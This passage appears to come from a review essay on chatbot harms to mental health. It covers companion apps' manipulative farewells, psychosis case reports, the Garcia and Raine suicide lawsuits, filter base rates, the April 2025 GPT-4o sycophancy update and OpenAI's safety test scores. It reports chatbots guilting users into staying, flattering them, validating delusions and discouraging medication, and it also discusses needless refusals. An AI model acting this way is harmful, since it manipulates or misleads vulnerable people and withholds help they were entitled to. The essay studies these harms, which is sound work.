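| A role-played grab at the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

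All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary farewell did. The paper's claim that they increase engagement "by up to 14×" applies only to the number of messages, since time spent rose about sixfold at most. Some of the extra messages were second goodbyes. In a sample of people who wrote back, 75 per cent repeated that they were leaving and 43 per cent replied politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

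These results count somewhat against De Freitas's later theory that such appeals work by making users feel responsible for the AI. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages. Guilt explained none of the effects, and enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. But the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might well feel guilty.

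A minute or so of extra conversation is not psychological harm, and nobody has followed users for long enough to see whether such replies make a habit harder to break. In another experiment by the same team, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially if the chatbot was needy or coercive, so a company might drop those tactics for commercial reasons alone. It is more likely to keep the hint that there is one more thing to say, because that kept people talking longest and only 4 per cent of those who replied to it objected.

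## First-person accounts, case reports and lawsuits

Companies' records usually end when the user closes the app. A patient, a psychiatrist or a bereaved parent can often describe what the person was like beforehand, what they did next and whether they recovered. These accounts are also the main evidence on clinical crises.

A single well-documented case can prove that a path to harm exists. For example, a chat log and medical notes might show that a chatbot told a patient her medication was poison, and that she then stopped taking it and relapsed. But the case can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the people who had similar conversations and stayed well. It also can't prove that the chatbot caused her relapse, because nobody can observe the same patient without the chatbot.

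ChatGPT has so many users that some will develop a psychotic illness by coincidence while using it. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop such an illness each year, about 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 would do so in a year, even if ChatGPT harmed nobody. Some of them would discuss their delusions with it.

Doctors who suspect a drug of causing symptoms ask whether the symptoms began after the patient started taking it, faded when the patient stopped, and came back when the patient resumed. They can ask the same questions about a chatbot, but other things have usually changed at the same time.

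### Users' own accounts

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked American adults who said they had personal experience of mental health problems to describe a bad experience with a conversational AI. They sorted 290 accounts from 279 people into 21 kinds of negative psychological impact.

| What the AI affected | Kinds of impact | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings with AI | 5 | Over-reliance, attachment, loss of trust in AI |
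| Behaviour | 4 | Stronger false beliefs, social withdrawal |
| Emotions | 5 | Distress, feeling unsupported, regret |
| Sense of safety | 2 | Feeling watched, feeling discriminated against |
| Mental health | 1 | Worse anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress |
| Identity | 4 | Lower self-regard, existential crisis |

The survey can't show how common any of these are, because only people who had already had a bad experience could take part. But some users thought the effects were serious. About half said the experience had interfered with their daily activities. The effects lasted a few weeks in 28 per cent of the accounts, and up to a year or more in 8 per cent.

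Some of the 21 impacts may not be harmful. For example, one participant stopped trusting AI's advice after it suggested calling the police on their mother following an argument, and that loss of trust may simply reflect a more accurate view of how reliable the AI's advice is.

Cautious replies could also upset people. One participant who asked about ways to reduce anxiety became more anxious when the AI refused to help without properly explaining why. Another felt that the AI had dismissed a problem with a friend by being too cheerful. By contrast, a participant who had become attached to AI wrote that "it was the only way I was being heard".

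Linnea Laestadius and colleagues (2022) studied such attachment in *Too human and not human enough*, analysing 582 posts about mental health written on Replika's Reddit forum between 2017 and 2021. Some users depended on Replika emotionally and felt that it had needs and feelings they had to look after, yet it did not respond reliably when they needed support.

These posts support De Freitas's theory of caregiving better than his team's short experiment on farewells did, because they show that some users come to feel responsible for a companion. It's unclear from the posts how many users feel this way, since those who don't had little reason to write about it.

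### Delusions during long chatbot use

Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality, which can involve delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first clinical reports to link it to conversations with a chatbot. It describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with a dead relative. López González describes what is evidently the same case in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The woman's brother had died three years earlier, and she hoped a chatbot could bring him back digitally. It told her, "You're at the edge of something." Her experience of working on language models did not protect her.

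*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists her other risk factors: depression, anxiety, stimulant use and about two nights without sleep. She recovered enough to stop taking antipsychotic medication but kept using the chatbot, and her symptoms returned. Either the continued chatbot use or stopping the medication could explain the relapse.

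Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports the case of a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital with delusions of grandeur, hallucinations and a week of total insomnia. They found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. It had told her a boy or girl she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up at night to talk to it for five hours.

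The girl had also been lonely and bullied, had a family history of mood disorders, probably had a virus and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her mania cleared up within three weeks of intensive treatment at home. About two months after she first went to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She might have developed the disorder without the chatbot, but the chatbot could still have triggered or worsened her first episode.

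Lack of sleep can trigger mania, and it may be a simpler explanation for her case than flattery. A video game that kept her awake for five hours a night might have done the same damage. If sleep loss was the cause, a more truthful chatbot would have helped her very little, but a limit on night-time use might have helped a lot.

In other cases, the chatbot interfered with treatment. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a report on a 19-year-old man in his first psychotic episode, who called his chatbot Noah and spent several hours a day talking to it. The chatbot agreed with his fear that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him not to take his antipsychotics. He improved after doctors gave him a long-acting injection and helped him use chatbots more safely and reconnect with people. The injection may explain most of his improvement, but the case still shows how a chatbot's advice could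 plausibly prolong an illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose mania was caused by drugs, but whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

Over-reliance can lead to psychosis without any emotional bond. Abesadze and colleagues include the case of a 60-year-old man with no known psychiatric history who replaced table salt with sodium bromide because of misinformation from a chatbot, which he didn't check. The bromide poisoned him, and he became paranoid and began to hallucinate. Unlike the other patients, he had a physical illness with a known cause.

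### How conversation could strengthen a delusion

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose a mechanism for such cases. Folie à deux is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. In their account, an isolated user spends long sessions with a chatbot and mentions a suspicion. The chatbot, which developers have trained on human approval, tends to agree. The user becomes more convinced and writes more emphatically. Because the chatbot's replies depend on the earlier conversation, it then agrees more strongly. The user also feels closer to the chatbot and sees less of the people who might have disagreed.

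A simple calculation shows why the same chatbot might affect people so differently. Suppose one agreeable reply raises a user's conviction by 1 point, and each point gained leads to a further g points in the next exchange. If g is below 1, the total gain is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the user's conviction rises by a total of 2 points, which is only a slight increase. If g is 0.9, it rises by 10 points, and if g is 1 or more, it keeps growing for as long as the conversation continues. A sister who says "that doesn't sound right" would lower g, so isolation could matter a lot.

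Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini talk to each other, with one playing a user who was paranoid to some degree. In 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is useful evidence about chatbots, but a model imitating a paranoid person may not change its beliefs as a real patient would.

Psychosis may also begin before heavy chatbot use. In *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026), Julia Sheffield, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, said that people whose psychosis is just starting are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences. They may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, and its answers may then make them worse.

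Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) describe a similar interaction between vulnerable users and sycophantic chatbots in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, and call their mechanism provisional. According to *Characterizing the spiral*, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

### How many cases there are

The number of published cases is easy to overstate. The 35 cases that Abesadze and colleagues refer to are 35 publications, only a handful of which are detailed reports on individual patients. The list also includes a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, several opinion pieces, a review of 36 cases reported in the media, and Moore and colleagues' analysis of 19 users' chat logs. One of the larger entries describes 38 patients in a psychiatric service whose notes mentioned potentially harmful chatbot use, involving suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as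 well as delusions.

*Characterizing the spiral* points out that most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment or long-term follow-up. It is therefore often unclear whether the person had a new psychotic illness, an existing undiagnosed one, or odd beliefs that fell short of a disorder.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, provide a better count. They searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people with psychosis, about 1 in 7,700 patients, whose notes indicated that using a chatbot had made it worse. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. Another 17 had psychosis and had used or mentioned AI in ordinary ways, such as looking up recipes.

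| | Chatbot use made psychosis worse | Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use | Ordinary contact with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| In their first psychotic episode | 61% | 29% | 18% |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 86% | 79% | 94% |

People in a first psychotic episode were not necessarily healthy before it. Most of the 28 patients had already received some psychiatric treatment. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Doctors may also take a fuller history when a patient first becomes psychotic, which would make them more likely to record chatbot use.

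The true number could be well above 28, because a case appears in the records only if somebody asked about AI and noted the answer. If more psychiatrists start asking, as Bergson and colleagues recommend, recorded cases will rise even if chatbots do no more harm than before. Better recording may be one reason 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period also made up about 57 per cent of the time the study covered, and far more people were using chatbots by then.

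Bergson and colleagues say their figure of 0.013 per cent agrees with OpenAI's estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users and 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means little, because their figure is a percentage of patients, not of users or messages.

Doctors have also had different impressions of how common such cases are. The Vanderbilt team began its study after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that after reading the news he had expected many such patients, but they never came. Both impressions may be right, because 24 cases in 23 months is about one a month at a large medical centre, which would be easy to miss in a busy clinic.

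Press coverage can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. In October 2026, Harrison Dupré covered *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) for Futurism, under the headline claim that chatbots "appear to be causing serious psychological harms". The paper reviews and interprets earlier work. It adds an argument about how harm might happen, but no new data or cases.

### Whether "AI psychosis" is a diagnosis

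Critics call "AI psychosis" a pseudo-diagnosis because it sounds like a medically defined illness but isn't one. In a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) republished that August, Ashleigh Golden of Stanford said that the term was not in any diagnostic manual, but that people had coined it in response to a real and worrying pattern. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association said in the same article that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. A year later, the association's magazine put the term in quotation marks in the headline *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (American Psychological Association, 2026). The article's summary still referred to "AI-induced psychological harm", which implies a cause that the case reports have not established.

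The critics are right about the label. The 28 patients at Vanderbilt had several diagnoses, including schizophrenia in seven and bipolar disorder with psychotic features in another seven. These illnesses need different long-term treatment. A family that thinks the chatbot is the whole problem might take away the phone and see no need for a psychiatrist.

Torous and two colleagues suggest classifying cases by the chatbot's role instead. It can be a catalyst that brings on new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author that develops a harmful story with the user, or the object of the delusion. Bergson and colleagues used this scheme and found no cases in which the chatbot was a co-author. That may be because they relied on doctors' notes, and recognizing a co-author would require reading the chat log.

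The patients' distress is still real, and rejecting the label doesn't settle whether chatbots contribute to it. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, a researcher named Chancellor says that AI can start a downward spiral without creating the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. That fits the published cases better than the view that chatbots cause delusions in healthy people, or that they make no difference.

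### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits can produce evidence that doctors rarely see, because courts can order companies to hand over chat logs and internal documents. But each side chooses which parts to emphasise, and many cases end before a court decides what happened.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. She also sued the company's founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14.

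Garcia alleged that her son became withdrawn and quit basketball after he started using the app in 2023, and that he grew deeply attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*. She also alleged that characters had sexual conversations with him, that one posed as a psychotherapist, and that the company had released a defective product to children without adequate warnings. The chat logs she quoted include messages about suicide and a final exchange in which the *Game of Thrones* character urged him to come home to it.

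The logs are strong evidence of what he read, but not of what he would have done without the app. A therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder after he started using the app. The app may have made him ill, or he may have turned to it because he was becoming ill.

Character Technologies expressed its condolences and announced new safety measures. It said that the user had edited some of the characters' replies, and that the most sexually explicit ones were in his own words. In court it argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output.

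In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true, so her ruling was not a finding that the app had caused the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. They did not disclose the terms, and the settlement left undecided whether the app had caused the death.

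### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. According to his parents, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

The Raines alleged that ChatGPT validated those thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his mother, helped him plan his death and offered to draft a suicide note. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened, and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he had.

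Soon after the suit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In its answer to the suit that November, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had been suicidal long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. It also said he had told ChatGPT that people around him had ignored his appeals for help.

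Both sides' counts could be accurate. A reply that gives the number of a suicide crisis line also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions may include many attempts to help. But a hundred good replies would not make up for a few that encouraged him. To judge the conversations, a court would need to read them in order and see what he did after each one. OpenAI filed the logs under seal, so the public has only the excerpts that the two sides selected.

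By the end of 2025, no court had tested either account at trial, and plaintiffs in California had filed seven more lawsuits accusing OpenAI of contributing to suicides or delusions. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many people were harmed, since it also depends on publicity, lawyers and whether a family finds the chat logs.

Media coverage is similarly selective. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians thought a chatbot had played a part. According to the paper, journalists' and relatives' descriptions of dependence should not be treated as clinical measurements.

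### Users who say a chatbot kept them alive

Some users credit a chatbot with saving their lives. The best-known evidence is the 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, which De Freitas cites. Of the 1,006 student Replika users surveyed, 30 said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers had not asked about this directly, so they are unlikely to have suggested the answer.

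These reports deserve to be taken seriously, since the students knew better than anyone how they had felt that night. But they couldn't know what they would have done without the chatbot, and most people who think about suicide do not attempt it. Suppose 100 people in crisis talk to a chatbot, and 98 of them would have survived without it. Every survivor might honestly say that the chatbot saved their life, whether it saved the other two or nobody.

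The survey also could not include anyone who had died, or easily reach users who had quit Replika because it made them feel worse. Lawsuits over suicide have the opposite bias, because they follow a death and people don't sue over conversations that helped. Comparing 30 grateful students with a handful of bereaved families therefore can't show whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause.

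Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite a national randomised trial in which a chatbot that experts had fine-tuned reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. This is indirect evidence that a well-designed chatbot could help people in a crisis, but a companion app may behave very differently from a tool built for mental health.

Researchers could randomly assign users in crisis to a chatbot that gives them the number of a crisis line or to one that offers to connect them to a counsellor immediately. Both groups would be offered help, because no ethics board would approve a comparison group of suicidal people left without it. By following up everyone who agreed to take part, including those who stopped using the chatbot, researchers could find out which group was more likely to reach a person and which was safer a month later.

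## Tests of technical filters and safer model behaviour

A chatbot's software has to detect a crisis before it can connect the person to a counsellor. Companies often use technical filters for this, but critics doubt that filters can prevent the harms of misplaced trust. In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments on ChatGPT's flattery and related problems. They concluded that users, developers and policymakers would have to act together.

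Whether technology can prevent most of the harm depends on which technology the critics mean. A company can use a filter to check the model's messages, retrain the model to write different ones, or redesign the interface so that people think before they read them.

### How a filter works

A typical filter uses a classifier, usually a small model trained on labelled examples, which scores how likely a message is to be harmful, say from 0 to 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the software blocks the message, redirects the user or flags the conversation for review. With a threshold of 0.7, a message that scores 0.83 triggers one of these actions.

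According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT automatically blocked replies that its classifiers identified as breaking safety rules. If the company detected that a user was planning to hurt someone else, it sent the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who could ban the account. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

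OpenAI admitted that some harmful content had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and said it was adjusting its thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would flag the message that scored 0.65, but also every harmless message with a similar score.

### A detector for one million users

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users in 2025 had heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, which would be 1,500 people in every million users. Suppose a company with one million users and the same rate of attachment has a detector that catches 90 per cent of these people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

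| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heightened attachment | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No heightened attachment | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12 per cent of the flags are correct, because heightened attachment is rare. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 740 users without heightened attachment, instead of 1 in 100.

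Acting only on users flagged in two separate weeks would make a larger share of the flags correct. If the detector's mistakes were independent from week to week, the company would correctly flag 1,215 people and wrongly flag about 100, so about 92 per cent of its flags would be right. The real improvement would be smaller because mistakes tend to repeat. For example, a novelist who drafts love scenes with a chatbot might trigger the detector every week.

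The harm from false alarms depends on how the company responds to a flag. Suggesting a break to 9,985 people who don't need one does little damage, but locking them out or alerting their relatives could do a lot. Correct flags also need care, because in the companion chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, most histories with signs of over-reliance showed no sign of harm.

### What single messages leave out

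Only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages in those chats showed any sign of over-reliance, and many of those would look ordinary to a stranger. "Can I tell you about my day?" is harmless on its own, but someone who writes it every evening for a year and has stopped phoning his friends may have a problem. A filter that scores one message at a time cannot detect either sign, because neither appears in a single message.

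Nguyen and colleagues' detectors missed every example of users telling the chatbot they didn't need to talk to other people, and every example of users returning to it compulsively. These behaviours are among the most direct signs of social displacement and emotional dependence. The coders had found only six examples across both behaviours, so detectors might do better with more data. But these detectors could use up to five later messages as context for each message they judged, and a filter working during a live conversation would not have those.

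The same reply can also help one person and harm another. A Reddit user in Noshin and Sultana's study described a conflict with a colleague to ChatGPT, which replied that the user's feelings were completely justified. The user later decided they had read too much into the situation. Someone whose colleague really was a bully might have needed that reply.

A filter can't tell these cases apart by the words alone, and experts who read the conversation may also disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time when they rated ChatGPT's replies in such conversations as desirable or undesirable. A classifier trained on their ratings would learn from inconsistent examples.

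### Long conversations

OpenAI said in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In its example, a user who mentions suicide is first given the number of a crisis line, but many messages later gets an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. A filter separate from the model should catch such an answer if it is plainly dangerous, but a filter that checks one message at a time will probably miss it if it is dangerous only because of something the user wrote an hour earlier.

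In its assessment of chatbots as mental health support for teenagers, Common Sense Media (2025) also found that good answers to single messages hid failures that appeared over several turns. This finding matters because it comes from outside the companies that supply most of the other test results.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations it had chosen as likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In the company's tests, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 per cent when the warning signs were spread over separate conversations. OpenAI doesn't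 give the starting rates, so 50 per cent could mean a rise from 60 to 90 per cent or from 20 to 30.

The summaries show that software can look for patterns across conversations, which weakens the objection about single messages. But they cover self-harm and harm to others, not emotional reliance. The company also keeps them only for a limited time, whereas the grieving man's bond took a year to form.

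### Under-use and needless refusals

A filter can act only on messages that people send, so it does nothing for those who avoid AI that could help them, and it may lead more people to avoid it. Noshin and Sultana report that ChatGPT repeatedly sent a Reddit user links to a mental health crisis line while the user was trying to correct its mistakes. In Chandra and colleagues' survey, a participant who had asked for help with anxiety became more anxious after a refusal. Unnecessary refusals might put people off AI much as visible errors do, though the experiments on algorithm aversion didn't test this.

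A model can be made safer without refusing more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than the company's earlier models, and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary caveats. Fewer needless refusals and caveats should remove one reason for avoiding AI, but they won't persuade a patient who rejects sound advice because it came from a computer program.

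### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Altering a model can do far more good or harm than filtering its messages. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). An ordinary filter would have been little use, because a reply that praises a bad plan has no forbidden content.

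The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for replies like those users had given a thumbs up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is only moderate evidence that training on approval makes models flatter people, because the company changed several things at once and called its assessment early.

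Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which mostly looked good, and tried it on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern, and it went with the users' response. OpenAI's published rules for ChatGPT already had a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025), but the company had not checked whether the model followed it.

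OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. No course in AI literacy could have reached so many people so quickly. OpenAI also promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. But restoring an earlier version didn't make GPT-4o safe. Moore and colleagues analysed delusional conversations, and most of those where the model was known involved some version of GPT-4o.

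### Training for distress and emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's replies. If a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, the updated model should answer that it is there to add to what people give the user, not to replace it.

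OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in a test of emotional reliance rose from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent, so the share of unacceptable ones fell by 95 per cent. Two other measures showed smaller improvements.

| Who or what judged the replies | Conversations | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated grader | Difficult test cases | GPT-5, August 2025 version | 95% |
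| OpenAI's estimate | Real use of ChatGPT | GPT-5, August 2025 version | about 80% |
| Clinicians | Difficult test cases | GPT-4o | 42% |

The 95 per cent figure probably makes the model look better than it is. OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so a different model would tend to do better on it even if it were no better overall. If two equally good models each failed on a random 10 per cent of conversations, a test made up only of the first model's failures would give the first a score of 0 and the second about 90. The clinicians' figure is more believable because it doesn't depend on an automated grader, although it is hard to compare with the others because the clinicians used an older model for comparison. A fall of 42 per cent would still be a real improvement.

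All these figures describe replies, and a better reply may not change the person who reads it. OpenAI's sample answer about real people ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. The question could help a user understand why he avoids people, or it could just keep him talking. Common Sense Media criticises chatbots for ending replies with questions and wants them to refer teenagers to human care quickly.

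In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, warmer versions of the same model caused more separation distress. This gives some reason to expect that a company could reduce that distress by making its model less warm, though the trial found no matching difference in mental health.

Reducing one kind of misplaced trust doesn't necessarily reduce another. On a test of about 4,000 factual questions, the updated model's rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 per cent, so a student who copied its answers without checking them would have been a little worse off.

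### Tests with simulated users

Fixed tests measure how a model replies to a conversation written in advance. Shortly before it released GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad replies and adapts each message to the model's last reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that this can expose problems that emerge only over a long exchange. The score is the share of the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's policies.

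OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores for several versions of ChatGPT's default model.

| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 90.1% |

Safety does not improve with every release. The self-harm score fell by a statistically significant amount between June and August, while the fall in the emotional reliance score could have been due to chance. Small differences per reply add up over a conversation. If failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 20 per cent chance of containing at least one bad reply at a score of 98.9, and a 55 per cent chance at 96.1. Ordinary conversations should go wrong much less often than this, because failures probably cluster in a few conversations and most real users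 aren't trying to provoke them.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the lower self-harm score. It had found no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The GPT-4o episode gives reason to be uneasy when good results from real use outweigh a bad test. This case differs somewhat, because OpenAI was counting bad replies and not only asking whether users were pleased. OpenAI also describes its prepared tests as closer to a worst case than to normal use. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all of the company's tests of how safely it handled difficult requests.

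OpenAI's scores are hard to compare over time. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4 per cent for self-harm in the May 2026 report and 81.6 per cent in the August one. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and test conversations change, and that it may also have updated the older models. Scores would be much easier to compare if an independent laboratory kept one unpublished test and ran it on every new model.

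None of these scores apply to companion apps, where attachment is part of what the company sells. The nearest equivalent is De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells, which found large differences between apps without any help from the companies. But its conversations were only a few messages long, and a year of regular use is harder to simulate. Some of OpenAI's measures would also be hard for a companion company to copy. For instance, OpenAI now trains ChatGPT not to take part in romantic role-play with users under 18, but an app that sells romance to adults could hardly apply that rule to all its customers.

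### Interfaces that make people think first

Changing the interface may better prevent the student's error of copying a wrong answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation of the AI's advice.

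The designs helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more than they helped others. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people who enjoy such thinking less are more likely to over-rely on AI, so the designs may be less effective for the people at greater risk.

Making people commit to an answer first could also lead them to reject good advice. If committing caused the fallible user in the hundred cases to reject three more of the AI's wrong answers and three more of its right ones, she would over-rely less but still score 77. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments made their own estimate first and then gave good advice too little weight, but no group saw the advice first, so the results can't show that committing was the cause.

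Newer work covers AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which adding friction, or handing over only some of the steps, changed how people relied on the agent. Such a change is an improvement only if people reject more bad output without also rejecting more good output. The evidence on learning is more encouraging for tutors that support students' own attempts. None of these methods helps the grieving man much, because he has no answer of his own to commit to before he starts a conversation.

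### What users prefer

Companies have these tools but may lose customers by using them. Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o in OpenAI's trial, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred flattering advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chooses between versions by asking users which they prefer will often pick the riskier one.

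OpenAI may have a financial reason to keep people using ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. That August, the company wrote that its goal wasn't to hold people's attention. Its plans may have changed in between, and a strategy paper doesn't prove how engineers train a model, but outsiders can't check which aim OpenAI puts first when the two conflict.

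The conflict between safety and popularity may be smaller than first impressions suggest. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions lost most of their advantage in engagement within the month. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries. A company that waited a month before asking users for their opinion might find that the safer version is nearly as popular.

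### How far the claim holds

Filters largely cannot solve the problems caused by misplaced trust in AI. They are useful against explicit content, such as instructions for self-harm, and could save a life in a crisis. They are poorly suited to flattery and slow-growing attachment, because the words themselves are acceptable and the harm depends on who reads them and how often. They can do almost nothing about algorithm aversion.

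The claim is too strong if extended to all technical measures. Randomised experiments have shown that a model's warmth affects separation distress, that its agreement with users affects how they judge their own conduct, and that a tutor's design affects what students learn. Companies control all three. There is still no evidence that a safety update to a widely used product has left its users better off. OpenAI could find out by keeping a random share of willing users on the previous version for three months, then comparing both groups' loneliness, sleep and contact with friends. It already compares versions on real users before a launch, so the main change would be to measure different outcomes over a longer period.

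Some harm would probably remain even with an excellent model. If Zhao and colleagues are right about why people saw more of others during a break from AI, an honest, accurate assistant that did nothing to encourage attachment would still displace some human contact, and its users would need to ask colleagues less often as it improved.

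## Trials of user education, warnings and reminders

Schools and employers teach AI literacy, the knowledge of how AI systems work and fail that people need to use them well. They hope it will help users decide when to check a chatbot's answer and when to ask a colleague instead. Researchers often recommend this teaching but test it far less often, and the results are mixed.

### Showing people their own mistakes

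*Knowing About Knowing*, which linked under-use of AI to people overrating themselves, also tested a remedy. Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju gave 249 people six logic problems, then four more, then another six. For each problem, people chose an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion and chose again. The AI was right on two-thirds of the problems in the first and last sets, and on two of the middle four. During the middle set, about half of the participants received a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong.

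After the first six problems, people estimated how many they had got right. The table shows how those who misjudged their score did before and after the tutorial.

| | Underrated themselves | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73% before, 55% after | 46% before, 51% after |
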